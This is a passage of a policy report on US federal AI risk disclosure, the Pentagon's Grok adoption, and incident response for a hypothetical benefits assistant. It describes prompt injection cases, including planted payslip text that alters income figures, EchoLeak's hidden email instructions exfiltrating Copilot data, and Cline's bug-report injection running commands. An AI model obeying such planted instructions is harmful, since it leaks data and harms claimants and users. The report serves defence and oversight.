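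If an official decided that the benefits assistant was not a principal basis for decisions about benefits, the agency would not have to follow any of the minimum practices. Claimants would have more reason to want an explanation of the official's decision than of a waiver of a single practice.

None of these duties requires an agency to disclose a known vulnerability, since an agency that follows every practice has no waiver to publish. For deployed high-impact AI, the public list has a question on whether the agency tested the system, but none on what the tests found. The closest question is about the system's potential impacts and how the agency identified them. The benefits agency could truthfully answer "yes" to every question about safeguards without mentioning the letter that leaked a file.

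### What agencies have published since April 2026

Reporters at FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, contacted 28 agencies about the April deadline and checked what they had posted. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results:

| Agency | What it had published in April | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answers to all nine safeguard questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses | Retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them |
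| Labor | One high-impact use, with its safeguards | None reported |
| NASA | One high-impact use | Independent review not complete, and monitoring still in development |
| State | Two high-impact uses | No information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use | Not all requirements met |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact | The new label exempts them |
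| General Services Administration | A list of uses | No risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No update | All of the new information |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses.

FedScoop described only one waiver in use. The Energy Department had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department also classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it did not need the waiver. Most agencies did not mention waivers, although OMB requires agencies without any to say so.

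The government-wide numbers are harder to interpret. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses of AI, of which 12% were high-impact. Agencies decided that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the list, said many of those agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

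Agencies differ widely in how often they apply the high-impact label. Health and Human Services reported 447 uses and labelled two high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' tally of OMB's published data. The department also dropped the stricter label from the few uses that carried it a year earlier. FedScoop notes that one of these was work with Palantir to analyse data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. FedScoop could not tell from the published information whether the department had misclassified its uses.

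AI Analytics also counted what agencies reported about the safeguards for 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

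The last column looks worse than it is because only fully deployed high-impact uses have to answer these questions, and many of the 445 were still in development or pilots. The tally may also miss corrections that agencies later posted on their own websites. Among the uses with an answer, agencies reported completed testing for 45 of 127, or 35%, and an established appeal process for 16 of 128. Nobody audited these answers for the tally.

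Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs now gives less detail about its safeguards than it did in 2024. She said the department may still be taking the same precautions, but she had much less confidence in them because she could no longer see them.

### Homeland Security's revisions

In December 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explained its compliance with the Biden administration's rules clearly enough for readers to see how many systems were running without all the required safeguards. It identified 39 uses of AI that affected rights or safety, 29 of them deployed. DHS (2024) reported that 24 of the deployed uses already met the minimum practices, that OMB had approved short extensions for the other five, and that none needed a waiver.

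DHS missed the April 2026 deadline for its next major update and posted a revised list in July that was harder to follow. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares this list with the January version. Customs and Border Protection, the DHS agency that runs border checks, had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had already published.

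Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool from deployed back to pilot and deleted its safeguard answers, all of which had been "in progress". Pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices, but the tool had been operating since September 2025, and ICE did not explain why it now counted as a pilot.

A much better example in the same update is ICE's entry for a translation tool used in immigration interviews, which names the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. The benefits agency would owe its claimants a similar explanation, since interviewees, like claimants, could be harmed by an error they had no way to notice. But ICE had been using the tool since June 2025, about a year before the public list showed it in use, so anyone interviewed during that year could not have read the explanation first.

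Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (October 2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The missed deadline and the deleted answers support that criticism, but the translation entry shows that at least one office could produce a full explanation.

A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 may make future decisions harder to track. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objected in an interview for Wilkinson that such a waiver would need no independent privacy review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

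The DHS directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so DHS should still have to publish any waiver of OMB's minimum practices. But OMB's publication requirement might not apply if the chief AI officer waived a rule that exists only in the DHS directive.

### Grok and the Pentagon

The Pentagon adopted Grok, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after government reviewers raised concerns. Some of the evidence comes from documents and named officials, but several important parts come only from anonymous sources.

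In November 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out a classified review of language models. People familiar with the review told the Wall Street Journal (*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot*, 2026) that the NSA had found security concerns with Grok that Anthropic's Claude and other models did not share. They said the findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Because the review is classified, the public cannot check what the concerns were or how serious.

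According to the same newspaper's anonymous sources, the Pentagon's AI office also declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration. The sources said officials had trouble tracing the model's training data and thought xAI had not tried hard enough to attack its own system. In July 2025, under the Trump administration, the office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

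The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for other agencies, was also testing Grok. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the method on the record in an August 2025 interview. Testers ran a model first without a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its behaviour), then with one, and then with a hostile one. The results were to go to a safety board, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models* (2025).

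The resulting GSA report is not public, but in February 2026 the Wall Street Journal quoted its finding that Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unguarded configurations" probably means Grok running without added instructions or filters. If so, the finding shows that Grok depends heavily on outside protections, but it doesn't show how well Grok behaves with them.

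GSA official Josh Gruenbaum responded in a statement that the agency had followed its procedures, including a "comprehensive internal review". He said the agency stood by its decision to keep Grok "on schedule", which probably means on the list of products that agencies can buy. But anonymous sources told the newspaper that Grok was missing from USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns.

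Warnings also came from inside the Pentagon. Matthew Johnson, its chief of responsible AI, left in February 2026. People familiar with the matter said that Johnson's team had circulated memos about Grok's safety and that Johnson left partly because safety had become an afterthought. When asked for comment, Johnson pointed to a post that praised the team but neither confirmed nor denied these claims.

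On February 23, 2026, the news site Axios reported that xAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the use of Grok in classified systems. In mid-March, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to defence secretary Pete Hegseth, citing that report and the newspaper's account of the reviews. Warren (2026) asked ten questions and wanted answers by March 30, in unclassified form as far as practicable. The letter asks for:

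- the agreement itself, and the department's communications about it with Musk and xAI;
- the safeguards against leaks of classified information and against attacks such as data poisoning;
- a summary of the concerns that the NSA, GSA and Johnson had raised, and what the department had done about them;
- the plans for using Grok in classified and critical operational systems; and
- whether the department had carried out its usual testing and evaluation.

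The department does not appear to have published a reply.

Officials have been more open about Grok's benefits. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told the Wall Street Journal that the department was excited to work with xAI, which he called one of America's "national champion" AI companies. In a sworn statement in June 2026, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wrote that Grok had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Fields, 2026, *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*). He gave the statement in a lawsuit over pollution from an xAI data centre.

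That claim is specific and was made under oath, but an explanation also needs to include how many targets the forces could have struck without Grok. The reported passage leaves this out, along with how often Grok made mistakes. The government was also asking the judge to throw out the lawsuit, so it had a reason to emphasise how much it needed the data centre.

On August 31, the department announced that Grok and ChatGPT would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* quotes a promise that the government version of Grok would bring "immediate productivity gains."

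Applied to these public statements, the nine parts of an explanation give a patchy result:

| Part | What officials have said publicly |
|---|---|
| Flaw and evidence | No official description of the concerns |
| Why there is no fix | Nothing |
| Alternatives | Nothing about why the department needed Grok in addition to other models |
| Benefits | 2,000 targets in 96 hours; productivity gains |
| Protections | GSA mentions its internal review but no specific safeguards |
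| Residual risk | Nothing |
| Who accepted it, expiry date and stop conditions | Nothing |

Claude was one alternative, and the NSA had reportedly worried less about it. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, while xAI accepted those terms. By September 2026, the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The contract terms may therefore have mattered more than the security findings, but the officials did not discuss this trade-off in their statements.

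The department has a good reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy could use a list of Grok's weaknesses or a description of how it connects to classified networks. But the department could withhold both and still say whether it tested Grok, which official accepted the risk and when the decision comes up for review. It could answer the remaining questions in a classified annex for Congress, and it may have answered them privately.

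In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argues that the government was obliged to go further and suspend Grok. He reasons that agencies must stop using even an approved AI system when new evidence reveals risks they cannot adequately mitigate. His main evidence is that users got Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children. The argument is strongest for civilian agencies, because M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system and so probably could not have stopped the classified deployment.

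In both the Grok and benefits assistant cases, someone has to explain why they overrode a warning from the government's own reviewers. But the reported concerns about Grok are about the general behaviour of a model that several agencies might use in many ways, while the benefits agency's testers demonstrated one attack on one system. It is also not public whether the concerns about Grok remained unfixed when the Pentagon went ahead.

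### Lessons from cloud computing

The government faced similar pressure to move quickly when it adopted cloud computing, a period that Renee Dudley, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, has investigated for two years. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) identifies two weaknesses in how the government checks cloud services. The companies that sell the services pay the "independent" assessors who verify their security, and the small federal office that was supposed to ensure the services were secure was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

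Even an honest assessor has a reason to judge a vendor leniently if they depend on it for future work. Officials who rely on the assessment therefore need to know who chose the tests and who paid for them. The benefits agency used its own testers to find the leak, but it might rely on its vendor's figures for how well the model resists prompt injection. If so, it should label those figures as the vendor's and repeat the most important tests itself.

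Dudley also compares today's cheap AI deals with an offer Microsoft made after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. The company pledged $150 million in technical services to help the government improve its security, along with a "free" security upgrade. Dudley concludes that there is "no such thing as a free lunch". If a vendor offers the benefits agency a model at a discount, the agency should include the later price and the cost of switching vendors when it compares the assistant with caseworkers.

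In both the cloud case and the benefits case, an official has to judge a product that the agency did not build and cannot fully inspect. In the cloud case, though, weak assessments and understaffed reviews mainly leave flaws undiscovered. The benefits agency already knows about its flaw, so it could not blame a poor assessment if someone exploited it.

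## What must be ready before launch, and what happens when the flaw is exploited?

The benefits agency knows how an attacker is likely to fool its assistant, because its testers have done it. Most organisations have to guess what kind of attack to prepare for, but the agency can write a response plan for a specific one, rehearse it with the testers' documents and time each step.

### What the official guidance covers

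The main American guide to handling attacks is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, which NIST finalised in April 2025. This was the first revision since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes updated incident response recommendations and considerations*. The guide groups its advice under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Civilian agencies also have a 2021 playbook from CISA, which covers preparation, detection, containment, eradication and recovery. Eradication means removing what the attacker left behind and dealing with the weakness that let the attacker in.

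Both are general guides, and NIST expects to revise its own for AI. In May 2026 it brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the guide as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that some US agencies now use for advanced AI.)

The newest federal advice on AI incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), only partly fits the benefits assistant. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. An assistant that follows an instruction that an attacker planted in a payslip falls outside that definition, but much of the advice on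 shutting down a system and keeping evidence still applies.

CISA's most recent guidance deals with attackers who use AI agents to break into networks. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the agency wants faster containment, tighter access controls and "advance authorization". Advance authorization is useful against any fast attack because responders don't have to find someone to give them permission before they act.

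### Where a known flaw changes the plan

If an attacker exploits an ordinary website flaw, responders take the page down, programmers repair it, testers repeat the attack to confirm that it fails, and the page goes back up. The agency can take the same steps after a prompt injection attack, except that it cannot repair the flaw.

| Stage | Flaw with a fix | Known flaw without one |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Staff rehearse a plausible attack | Staff rehearse the attack their testers carried out |
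| Detection | Staff look for general signs of a break-in | Staff also know what a tampered document looks like |
| Containment | The affected function stays off until the repair | The function has no repair date, so the fallback may run for months |
| Eradication | Programmers remove the weakness | Staff remove the planted text and its effects, and the weakness stays |
| Recovery | The function returns once the repair passes its tests | The function returns only if an official accepts the risk again |

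Rolling back to an earlier version, a common emergency measure, also works less well here. NSA and its partners advise organisations to be able to return quickly to the last version of a system known to be good. This helps if a new model caused the problem. But every version of the benefits agency's model is vulnerable to planted text, and an older one may be more so.

### What must exist before launch

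The agency should have all of the following working before the first claimant uploads a payslip:

- An incident lead, with a deputy for nights and holidays, who can switch the assistant off without asking anyone. This should not be the director of claims, who accepted the risk and may be reluctant to conclude that the decision was wrong.
- Separate switches for separate functions. The agency needs to be able to stop the model from reading payslips while claimants continue to upload them. NSA and its partners also recommend a way to block a suspicious user at once, and a way to cut all incoming connections to the model.
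- A manual fallback with people assigned to it. If Eastfield receives 300 payslips a day and each takes three minutes to type in, the fallback needs 15 hours of work a day, or about two caseworkers.
- A way to undo changes. Each time an income figure changes, the system should keep the old figure, the new one and the document behind the change.
- Vendor contacts who answer outside office hours, and a contract that supports them.
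- Logs of what the model read, what it returned, which tools the system used and which version of the model was running.
- Stop conditions that staff can measure.

Staff have to test the switches on the live system, because an untested switch might also take down the upload page. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that responders be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. It also recommends at least one AI incident exercise a year, and the benefits agency should hold its first before launch.

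The fallback also gets weaker with time. Caseworkers who have not typed in a payslip for six months will be slower, and some will have moved to other jobs. Switching the assistant off for one day a month would keep them in practice and give the agency a fresh count of the mistakes people make without it.

The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, keep the old version available for some time afterwards, and preserve its own logs when the agency asks. An agency that tries to negotiate these terms during an attack has little leverage. According to Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026), the new federal logging rules will probably reach vendors through such contracts and service-level agreements.

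In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre, with American and other allied agencies, published guidance on AI agents. It advised organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*. The agency loses some efficiency by keeping two caseworkers from other work, and it should subtract that loss from the assistant's benefit.

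### Putting numbers on the stop conditions

Eastfield's limit is 2 wrong payments per 1,000 payslips, the rate for manual typing, but staff have no set period for counting them. The period matters because a short one gives small counts, which vary by chance.

Suppose staff count wrong payments in the latest 1,000 payslips and stop using the assistant when they reach three. An assistant as accurate as manual typing would reach three about 32% of the time. Waiting for six would reduce the chance of such a false alarm to under 2%, but an assistant that makes three times as many errors as manual typing would then have only about a 55% chance of triggering the stop in any 1,000 payslips. The agency should choose three, because with a fallback ready, stopping needlessly means only a few days of extra typing.

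Staff also have to look for wrong payments in order to count them. If they check 100 of the 1,000 payslips, an assistant with three times the permitted error rate will show no errors in that sample about 55% of the time. A wrong payment may also take a month to come to light. The agency therefore needs some faster signals as well:

| What staff watch | Limit | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| One claimant's data reaching another | 1 case | Switch the assistant off |
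| Wrong payments in the latest 1,000 payslips | 3 | Switch off payslip reading and check recent files |
| Planted text that changes a figure and gets past a caseworker | 1 case | Switch off payslip reading the same day |
| Claimants correcting the figure they see | More than 5 in two working days | Investigate the same day |
| Alerts with nobody reading them | One working day | Switch off payslip reading until someone can |

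The incident lead can stop the assistant before it reaches any of these limits, but should be required to stop it once it reaches one, because the reasons for waiting another day will always seem good to people who need the system.

### The federal logging memorandum

A log is a dated record of events in a system. In May 2026, OMB changed its logging rules for agencies with memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). It replaced a 2021 memorandum that had required agencies to keep vast amounts of data, some with no clear use. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) cites a December 2023 GAO finding that 20 of 23 agencies had missed a deadline under the old rules.

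The new rules apply to systems that agencies own or operate and to those that companies run for them, but not to national security systems or certain defence and intelligence systems. Agencies must:

- keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, where "searchable" means ready for immediate use and "retrievable" allows for steps such as moving data out of an archive;
- give log entries consistently accurate times;
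- collect logs that support eleven activities, including finding out which identity carried out an operation, which items someone opened, changed or destroyed, how much data an incident affected and how the attacker got in; and
- give logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a known or suspected compromise, as far as the law allows.

OMB describes AI as a tool that attackers use and that defenders could use to analyse logs. It does not list prompts, model outputs, tool calls or model versions among the things to record. An agency could still conclude that it needs to record them, because OMB wants logs that can identify the "attack vector", and in a prompt injection the vector is a piece of text.

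On August 20, 2026, CISA published more specific guidance, its Logging Reference Architecture, which OMB requires agencies to follow. According to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells logging services, agencies should log user prompts, system prompts, outputs, an agent's decisions and actions, and the model's lineage, with enough context to tell normal behaviour from a manipulated prompt. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports CISA's warning that a connected source can still be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps.

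The deadlines run from CISA's publication date. Agencies had to submit a logging plan by November 18, 2026, and must reach the "Intermediate" level of OMB's maturity scale by February 16, 2027 and "Advanced" by July 6. At the Intermediate level, logs have to cover at least 80% of the hardware and software in a system's inventory. When Eastfield's trial starts in March, the part that calls the language model could be in the up to 20% that isn't logged. Before signing, the director should ask specifically whether that part is logged.

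Barmettler also warns that an agency can reach the scale's Advanced level with logs searchable for only three months, even though the memorandum's basic requirement is still six. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends 90 to 180 days of analytics retention, plus longer-term storage. A federal customer that chose 90 days would fall short of OMB's minimum unless its longer-term storage was searchable too, and even 180 days is slightly less than six months.

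The identity requirement needs care when an AI assistant makes every change under one account, because the log will show only that "assistant" altered 300 files on Tuesday. Each entry should also name the claimant and the upload that led to the change.

### Why the evidence is harder to gather

A language model may return the false figure on one run and the correct one on the next, so an investigator can't count on reproducing the failure by repeating the attacker's input, as is often possible with ordinary software. If a planted line works 45% of the time, an investigator who tries it once has a 55% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even if 20 runs show that the line can make the model return the false figure, the investigator still needs a log from April 28 to establish what the model returned for a particular claimant that day.

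According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, such logs contain the text and files given to the model and its outputs, so investigators can look for suspicious wording and uncharacteristic responses. Timestamps may show that several attempts are related, and the logs can help identify the user or system that started each one.

Repeating the attack also requires the same model. If the vendor replaced it last week, the agency will learn little about the original attack by testing the new one. The agency's standing instructions and document reader may have changed too, so it should record their versions along with the model's.

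The cause may remain unclear even with good records. Microsoft notes that a failure can come from the interaction of training data, later adjustments, retrieved documents and the user's situation, and that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect. This matters less in the benefits case, because the agency knew the general cause when it accepted the flaw. Its investigators can concentrate on which documents carried planted text and whom the false figures hurt.

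Privacy is a harder constraint, because a complete log contains copies of claimants' payslips. OMB tells CISA to include guidance on preventing logs from capturing or exposing data unlawfully. Microsoft advises organisations to decide before an incident how to balance privacy defaults against investigators' needs, and accepts that this will mean compromising on both.

The benefits agency can avoid some of the copying by logging a reference to the original payslip, which is already in the case file, and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. It must still store the text that the document reader passed to the model, since that text may differ from what a person sees on the page. The agency could encrypt the text, open it only for an investigation or audit, and delete it after a year unless records law requires keeping it longer. NSA and its partners recommend storing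 logs so that nobody can change them, but then nobody can remove a medical detail that should not have been logged. The agency should therefore decide what to log before making the log permanent.

### Two real cases

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

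The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. For about four months, customers were using an assistant with a flaw that only Microsoft and the researchers knew about. The details became public in June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, gave it a CVE identifier and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The fix blocked this attack route but did not remove the underlying weakness.

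Attackers exploited a prompt injection flaw at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. Cline used a language model to sort bug reports from the public, and text in a report could make the model run commands on the company's systems. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw at the start of January 2026, got no useful reply and published it on February 9. Cline removed the AI sorting tool within about an hour.

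The containment was quick, but somebody had already used the flaw to steal a credential for publishing Cline's software, and that credential still worked. On February 17 an attacker used it to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a second AI agent on users' computers. Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Switching off the AI did not end the incident. Responders also have to replace every password and key that the model could have reached, and check that the old ones no longer work.

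### An attack on the Eastfield office

The protected version of the benefits assistant has no credentials and cannot open files, so the main danger is a false income figure. The following incident is invented and takes place on Tuesday, May 11, 2027, ten weeks into the trial.

- 9:10 a.m. A claimant checks her income on the agency's website, sees a figure $380 above her real net pay and corrects it. Hers is the sixth correction in two working days, which is over the limit, and the security analyst on duty gets an alert.
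- 9:25 a.m. The analyst compares the payslip with the text that the model received and the figure it returned. A line of small print at the foot of the page has nothing to do with pay and resembles the testers' attack. A caseworker had approved the false figure, so the analyst declares an incident. No data has leaked, but the analyst rates the incident as serious because a wrong income can cost someone the rent.
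- 9:40 a.m. The incident lead switches off payslip reading. Claimants can still upload, and their payslips now go straight to caseworkers. Payments due this week go out at each claimant's previous rate if the assistant read the latest payslip, because holding them back could hurt more people than the attack has.
- 10:15 a.m. Staff copy the logs and uploads to storage that nobody can edit. They ask the vendor to preserve its own records and to keep the current model available.
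- 11:30 a.m. A search of all 15,000 payslips since March 1 finds the same line in 140 of them. The first arrived on April 26.
- 2:00 p.m. Caseworkers phone some of the 140 claimants, who all turn out to have scanned their payslips with the same free phone app. They did not know about the small print. The lead tells the fraud team to leave them alone, and staff set the upload page to reject documents from the app.
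- 4:30 p.m. The two fallback caseworkers have typed in nearly all of the day's payslips. A colleague has spent the afternoon on the reports that the law requires.

The lead turned the model off 30 minutes after the alert, without anyone needing to know why this wording worked or who had planted it.

### Repairing the harm

The next morning the agency traces what happened to the 140 payslips:

| What happened | Payslips |
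|---|---|
| Contained the planted line | 140 |
| The model returned a false figure | 63 |
| The caseworker approved it | 22 |
| The claimant did not correct it | 13 |
| It affected a payment or a decision | 8 |

Staff have to correct 13 files by hand, because restoring the whole database from a backup would also erase two weeks of genuine changes. A caseworker opens each file, types in the figure from the payslip and records why it changed.

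Besides correcting the file, the agency should correct the decisions that depended on it. It underpaid six of the eight claimants and refused the other two. It should pay the difference and reverse the refusals without waiting for appeals, since a claimant who was refused in April may have believed the reason given. It should also ask whether the shortfall caused late fees or an eviction notice, and tell any other office that copied the false income, because a housing office that took the figure on May 3 will keep using it until someone tells them it is wrong.

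The search found only the wording staff already knew about. Someone could have planted a different line, so the agency rechecks all 3,300 payslips the assistant read from April 26 onwards. At three minutes each, this takes 165 hours, or just over a week for four caseworkers. They find no other planted text, but they find two wrong payments caused by ordinary misreadings. That brings the total to 10 wrong payments in 3,300 payslips, or about 3 per 1,000, which is above the agency's limit.

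The agency might check a random sample of 300 of the 11,700 payslips from before April 26. If none contains planted text, up to 1% of the 11,700, or 117 payslips, could still contain it, at the 95% confidence level. An agency with enough staff should check them all, starting with the claimants whose recorded income rose most.

### Returning to service

R. Alvarez's acceptance of the risk runs until August 31, but it rested on test results that the attack has contradicted.

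| | Tests before launch | The attack |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text that fooled the model | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | 63 of 140 (45%) |
| False figures that caseworkers caught | 19 of 22 (86%) | 41 of 63 (65%) |
| Tampered payslips that got past both | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 22 of 140 (16%) |

The testers had tried many wordings, most of which failed, and reported the average success rate. The attacker needed only one wording that worked and used it 140 times. The caseworkers also did worse when they did not know they were being tested, as the independent reviewer had predicted. The director had accepted a risk of less than 1% per tampered payslip, and the real figure was about twenty times as high. If the assistant restarted under the director's old approval, nobody would have accepted the risk the agency now knows about.

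We can learn less from the attack about how often to expect another. With one campaign in ten weeks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every eight years to more than two a month. That range assumes that attacks occur independently, but news of this one could encourage others.

NIST, NSA and CISA call for verifying and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. At Eastfield, programmers might add a second check that uses ordinary software to find the number printed beside "net pay" and sends the payslip to a caseworker if the model's figure is different. Testers then have to attack the new version with the line from the incident, variations on it and wordings of their own. They should report the result for the most successful wording as well as the average.

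Microsoft warns that a single test cannot verify a fix when outputs vary, and recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair, with written criteria for ending it. Testers would have to run a given line about 300 times without a success to show, at the 95% confidence level, that it now works less than 1% of the time, and the result would apply only to that line. If the agency also installs a new model, NSA and its partners advise a full evaluation of the model's accuracy, performance and security before it goes live.

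The director then has to decide again, using the incident report, the new tests and the reviewer's comments on both. The authorizing official should see them too, because the added software might be a major change that requires a new authorization. Any new acceptance should expire sooner than the first, perhaps after two months. The stop conditions should reflect what the agency has learned, for example by counting unexplained small print as an alert.

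The director can also decline to sign. Payslips come in many layouts, and the second check may send a third of them to caseworkers because the software can't find the net pay. With that extra work and two people reserved for the fallback, the assistant may no longer save enough time to justify the risk. By then, caseworkers will have been typing in Eastfield's payslips for several weeks, so the agency can measure how long claimants waited without the assistant.

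## Who must be told, and how soon?

An agency may have to file its first report before it knows how an attack worked. Under CISA's 2017 notification guidelines, a federal agency must report an incident within one hour of its security team identifying it. The analyst at Eastfield declared an incident at 9:25 a.m., so a short first report was due by 10:25. The paperwork that afternoon could add detail to that report but not replace it.

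*Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements*, which Young (2025) issued as director of OMB, sets most of the other American deadlines. The White House's list of memoranda up to June 2026 includes no replacement, though OMB could issue one before an attack in May 2027. The guidance does not apply to national security systems.

| Who reports | What triggers the duty | To whom | Deadline |
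|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | A security incident | CISA | One hour after the security team identifies it |
| US federal agency | An event whose cause or nature is still unknown after 72 hours of investigation | CISA | Once the 72 hours have passed |
| US federal agency | A major incident | CISA and OMB | One hour after the agency determines that it is major |
| US federal agency | A major incident | Congress and the agency's inspector general | Seven days after the agency finds a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred |
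| US federal agency | A major incident that is also a breach of personal information | Congress | A further report within 30 days of discovering the breach |
| US federal agency | A breach of personal information, depending on the risk of harm | Affected people | Without unreasonable delay |
| Manufacturer, under the EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product | ENISA and a national response team; affected users | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |
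| Manufacturer, under the EU Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting the product's security | The same | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
| Provider of a high-risk system, under the EU AI Act | A serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
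| Organisation responsible for personal data, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority; affected people if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; people without undue delay |

A major incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. An agency must also treat a breach as major if someone accesses, changes, deletes or takes the personal information of 100,000 or more people without permission. Eastfield's 140 payslips are far below that number. A breach of the original assistant, which could open every case file in the country, could have exceeded it.

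The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, more than a year before its rule against releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They also cover products already on the market. According to TechInformed (2026), the first warning needs little more than the manufacturer, the product and the type of notification, while details of severity and impact can wait for the final report. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available, so a manufacturer can owe one on a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. According to the law firm Jones Day, fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies still have to report, but regulators cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline for the first warning.

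The AI Act's duty starts later. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The serious-incident deadlines in the table cover only high-risk systems, so they should take effect on the same dates. Systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits are in the December 2027 group. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

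A European benefits agency that built its own assistant on a rented model would probably count as the provider of the system, and the vendor as the provider of the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the gaps in what each of these parties knows. In the Eastfield case, the agency would see the tampered payslips, but only the vendor could see whether the same wording was working against its other customers.

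### When an organisation counts as aware

None of these deadlines starts when the attack does. The first tampered payslip reached Eastfield on April 26, but nobody noticed until May 11.

Jones Day reports that, under the European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer becomes "aware" when an initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty" that attackers are exploiting its product. Orrick says the Commission wants "aware" read consistently with existing EU rules on personal data breaches and network security. A company that must report under several laws can therefore use much the same test for each.

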